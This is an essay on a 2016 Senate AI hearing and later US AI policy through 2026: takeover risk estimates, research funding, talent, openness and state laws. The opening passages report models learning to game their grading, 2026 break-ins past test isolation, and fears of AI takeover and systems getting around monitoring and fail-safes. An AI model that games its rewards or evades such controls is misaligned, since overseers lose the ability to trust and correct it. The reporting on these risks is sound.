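Paul Christiano wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five others. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the risk for the next year alone at about 10 per cent.

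He worries about the same problem as with the boat in the lagoon, but on a larger scale. Training rewards models for scoring high, which is not quite the same as being helpful, and the models are learning to game the grading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who hosted the lectures, said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

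Christiano's 10 per cent is a judgement, because there are no past takeovers from which to calculate the risk, and other well-informed people give very different figures. Cruz later asked Musk his Skynet question. Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on 'The View'* (2026) reports Musk's answer as "20% likely. Maybe 10%", over five to ten years. Spread over those years, that is well below Christiano's figure.

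The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rate the danger much lower. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI would change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They thought people could keep control with fairly ordinary measures, such as monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what a system can access. Horvitz listed several of these in 2016.

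Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before the break-ins of 2026. The break-ins weaken their case somewhat, because isolating a system under test from the outside world is one of the ordinary measures they rely on. They could fairly reply that the companies had isolated their systems badly. Christiano fears that future systems will get around such measures even when people apply them well.

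## What they asked the federal government to do

Horvitz, Moore and Brockman wanted the government to pay for research, train more people, measure progress and share data. The most common reason given at the hearing was that other countries might overtake the United States. In their written statements, the three did not ask Congress for limits on AI developers, despite the dangers they had described.

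### Staying ahead of China

Brockman wrote that the United States had "a lead, but hardly a monopoly" in AI. Chinese teams had won the top categories in an image-recognition contest that year, South Korea had declared a billion-dollar AI fund, and Canada, which had produced some of the technology behind the boom, was investing too. Engadget reported a worry that China and India could train far more computer scientists because they had far more people.

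The concern about China was well founded. In 2017 the Chinese government announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in late 2026 China's best models are only months behind those of the leading American companies. Neither India nor Russia, which Cruz also named, has produced a serious rival to them.

In 2016 this concern was mainly an argument for public spending. Cruz later turned it into an argument against regulation.

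### Research money

Brockman told the senators that the government's unclassified spending on AI-related research was about $1.1 billion in 2015, and that industry had spent $8 billion. He wanted federal spending to stay level or rise. He cited Jason Furman, then chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, who had pointed to evidence that the best level of spending on basic research for society was two to four times the actual level.

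The usual reason for such a gap is that a company cannot keep all the benefits of what it discovers. Suppose a project costs $10 million and produces benefits worth $30 million, but the company gets only $8 million of that because rivals copy the results. The company would lose $2 million, so it won't do the research, even though society would gain $20 million.

Applying Furman's range to the $1.1 billion gives $2.2 billion to $4.4 billion, though this stretches an estimate that was not about AI or about federal money alone. Brockman also weakened his case by writing that a basic advance in AI could lead to new products within months, "usually by whoever made the advance". If so, companies had good reason to pay for the research themselves. His better argument was that academics needed freedom to pursue ideas most experts rejected, as a few had done with neural networks.

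Chien said that AI was needed to explore the solar system but that there was "no clear financial motive" to pay for it, The Register reported. Moore said that colleagues using AI to build better prosthetic hands were struggling to find money.

For the 2026 fiscal year, the president requested $2.8 billion for AI research, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). That is about two and a half times Brockman's figure, or a little under double after adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough, because Congress decides what agencies get and officials have changed how they classify AI research.

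By contrast, federal research funding as a whole was falling. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the same budget request included $181.4 billion for all research and development, 6 per cent less than the estimate for 2025. For 2027 the White House proposed $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10 per cent cut to research outside defence (Buntz, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, 2026). At a hearing in September 2025, Senator Tammy Baldwin said the administration had cancelled more than $800 million in National Science Foundation grants and $8.9 billion in medical research grants (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI've Got a Plan*, 2026).

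The administration holds that public money should complement industry spending without duplicating it. That makes some sense when companies are spending so heavily on AI. Its critics reply that the cuts fall on the universities that produce new ideas and researchers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the country "seems set on destroying its public research funding system", according to Fortune (2025). Horvitz found it "hard to see the logic" of competing with other nations while making such cuts (Telecomlive's *Microsoft chief scientist Eric Horvitz is among rare senior executives*).

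### The talent war

Route Fifty (2016) quoted Moore as saying, "What keeps me awake at night is the talent war." In *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, Moore (2016) estimated from his experience in industry that a graduate with expert AI training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line. He did not show how he reached this figure or say whether it covered one year or a whole career.

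Moore worried most about losing professors to industry, because the country would also lose the experts they would have trained. He suggested copying countries that gave multi-year "star grants" to their top 100 researchers to keep them in universities. He did not say how much the grants should cost, but he said at the hearing that industry was offering packages of $2 million to $3 million to academics who switched. Matching those offers for 100 people would have cost $200 million to $300 million, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the 2015 federal AI research budget.

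Brockman was less worried about people moving between universities and companies, which he thought taught each side what the other knew. He suggested letting federal grants pay more competitive salaries, and cited Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, as someone who worked at both Stanford and Google. The Register described her as "snared away" from academia. She returned to Stanford in 2018, which somewhat supports Brockman's view, and Andrew Moore succeeded her at Google's cloud business.

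Moore's most ambitious request was to prepare a million high-school students for work in AI, according to the Computing Research Association and *U.S. Needs To Train More AI Experts To Stave Off Global Competitors* (Spice, 2016). Engadget wrote "middle school", perhaps because Moore told Thune that the effort should begin there, with more mathematics and science. He expected most of the million to drop out along the way. If 1 per cent stayed with the subject, 10,000 would remain, and only a few hundred might reach the witnesses' level.

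Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported by Business Standard in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18 per cent of their students and graduate programmes lost 27 per cent. The fall followed years of rapid growth, so enrolment is not necessarily lower than in 2016.

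Press coverage links the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. Tighter visa rules may also have contributed, since many graduate students in computing come from abroad. Moore had stressed the need to keep attracting them. He was right about the shortage of top experts. In 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But a national training programme mostly produces beginners, whose prospects are now much less certain.

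### Races, pictures and fixed tests

Brockman wanted the government to run or support public contests. His first example was a series of races for self-driving cars held by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In 2004 the best entrant covered seven miles of a 150-mile course in the Mojave Desert. In 2007 six of eleven teams completed a course modelled on city streets. He left out the 2005 race, in which five vehicles finished a desert course of about 130 miles.

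A contest can show that a technology is possible without showing how soon it will be safe or cheap enough to use. The races attracted engineers who went on to build commercial self-driving cars, but Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020.

ImageNet, his other example, tested whether a program could name the main object in a photograph, given five guesses from 1,000 categories. In 2012 the winning neural network was wrong about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Every team used the same pictures, so rivals could hardly dismiss the result, and many soon switched to neural networks.

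Yet Brockman also argued that fixed collections of data were "a poor way to measure performance" for modern systems. A program that labels photographs gets the same next picture whatever it answers, but a robot's movements change what it sees next, so an early mistake can lead to others. ImageNet, his best example of a useful contest, was itself the kind of fixed collection he wanted to move beyond. Another problem has since emerged with fixed tests, whose answers can end up in the data that models learn from.

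DARPA has kept running contests, including one from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair software flaws. Private groups do much of the public measurement of general AI. Besides METR, they include Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, and the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, is much closer to what Brockman had in mind.

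When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used software adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, it scored 70.3 per cent.

Brockman also asked the government to monitor the whole field and forecast when important applications would arrive. He wanted the public to have clear data as well. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation now tests advanced models, and an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. But in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information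 on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

### "Publishing everything they discover"

Brockman told the senators that industry laboratories were "publishing everything they discover". He meant basic research, since he added that companies kept the details of their products to themselves. DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, had published how its programs learned to play Atari games but not how it used similar methods to save energy in Google's data centres. Even so, "everything" was too strong. The Register pointed out that Apple published no AI papers and that no paper explained how IBM's Watson worked.

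He argued that publishing attracted the best scientists and let laboratories build on each other's results. He thought a company lost little by publishing, because whoever invented a technique was usually the first to use it. Openness had also drawn foreign researchers and companies to the United States, so he saw losing that openness as a serious risk.

OpenAI became much less open. In 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, saying people might misuse it. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did not disclose the model's size, training data or the computing power used, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The competitive reason contradicts what Brockman had told the Senate. The safety reason is harder to dismiss, because criminals and hostile governments can also use a published method. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders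 to check whether a model is safe.

In January 2016, ten months before the hearing, Brockman's co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to him, Altman and Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". OpenAI published the email in 2024 during a dispute with Musk. Sutskever thought that sharing was right for the time being, so the email does not show that Brockman misled the senators.

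Brockman expected openness to keep AI research centred on the United States, but it has also helped China, the country's main competitor, to catch up. In 2025 OpenAI released two models for anyone to download, though the best such models now come from Chinese companies.

### Data, test beds and standards

Moore asked for an Open Knowledge Network, which would store facts in a form that programs could use. One entry might link a drug to the disease it treats, and another might link the disease to a gene, so that a program could connect the drug to the gene. The network was intended to cover "every known concept" in science, business, medicine and human affairs. Moore compared it to the internet, which had connected computer systems that previously could not exchange information.

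In 2023 the National Science Foundation and other agencies put $26.7 million into a prototype network. By then language models had learned a great deal from ordinary text, without anyone first arranging it into a network, though a network would still make it easier to check where a fact came from. Horvitz more modestly asked for easy access to government datasets, with protection for privacy and security. A 2019 law required federal agencies to publish data in machine-readable form by default.

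On regulation, Moore wanted experiments and "test beds", where companies could try a technology while officials learned what rules it needed. He warned that without progress on rules, American inventions would "take root abroad". Horvitz wanted governments, industry and civil society to develop guidelines, which might later become "more formal industry standards" as long as these did not impede innovation. He did not say whether they should be voluntary. The voluntary risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023 describes how organisations can look for problems but does not limit what they may build.

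### Three witnesses on a commission

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it. The *Final Report* lists Chien, Horvitz and Moore among the commission's 15 members, but not Brockman. The commission's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) put more money for AI research first.

The final report, published in 2021, ran to 756 pages. It called for non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The president requested $2.8 billion for that year, less than a tenth of the target, even though his request included defence agencies. VentureBeat reported that Moore and Horvitz abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. By then Moore ran AI at Google's cloud business and Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientist.

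### Cruz against regulation

In September 2023 Cruz proposed that Congress "pause before we regulate", in a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Sen. Cruz*. He argued that Congress understood too little about AI to write good rules, that new requirements would burden start-ups most, and that laws on credit and discrimination already applied. He also complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering", though he had asked witnesses about Skynet at his 2016 hearing. He reminded colleagues that he had warned about China since that hearing.

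By May 2025 Cruz chaired the full committee, and at the hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) he cited the internet as his model. He said that Washington had regulated it lightly in the 1990s, and that the American economy, once about the same size as Europe's, was now more than 50 per cent larger. But he attributed part of that difference to shale oil and gas, and exchange rates and population growth also affect the comparison. He also cited a ten-year ban on internet taxes, but the 1998 law initially lasted three years and left states free to enforce their consumer protection laws online.

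Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that agreed standards and public research would help American companies move faster. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, Altman had suggested in 2023 that the government license the most powerful models, but now joined other executives in urging a hands-off approach.

Cruz did support some rules. He sponsored the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. In September 2025 he announced the Sandbox Act, a bill to let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules that obstructed their use of AI. Applicants would have to agree to reduce risks to health and consumers. The bill resembles Moore's test beds, but Moore wanted experiments that would lead to better rules, while Cruz emphasised relief from existing ones.

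### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax bill that would have banned states and localities from regulating AI for ten years (Brown and O'Brien 2025, *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI*). Supporters feared that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies while China advanced. An article in Lawfare objected that Congress had done "almost nothing" about the dangers of AI and was now trying to stop the states from acting.

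Cruz rewrote the clause for the Senate and tied it to federal broadband money, but on 1 July senators, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition was less solid than the vote suggests. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning research group that opposed the ban, thought the ban had failed because of how its supporters fitted it into a budget bill, and noted that Cruz had promised to bring it back. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

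Horvitz did not publicly attack the ban. The Guardian's *Regulation ‘done properly’ can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist* originally said he had, but the newspaper corrected the article in June 2025. Horvitz used the words "hold us back" when describing what opponents of regulation say. He himself thought that guidance and controls were part of advancing the field and that regulation "can speed us up done properly". Microsoft told the newspaper that it wanted federal rules for the most advanced models to override state ones, with room for states to act in their traditional areas. Horvitz was still calling for AI governance in February 2026, according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence*.

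Three states now have laws aimed at developers of the most advanced models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe these laws.

| State | Takes effect | Some of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report safety incidents within 15 days |
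| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 |

These laws differ, but a company could meet both reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. New York's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Cruz's point about start-ups is weak there. It is stronger against state laws that cover anyone who uses AI, for instance to screen job applicants.

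Cruz had called licensing "extremely onerous" in 2023. The executive order of June 2026 said it created no licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Another Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), argues that the government now licenses such models in practice.

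Cruz had also criticised President Biden for preparing the way for audits of AI. In December 2026 the Trump White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).
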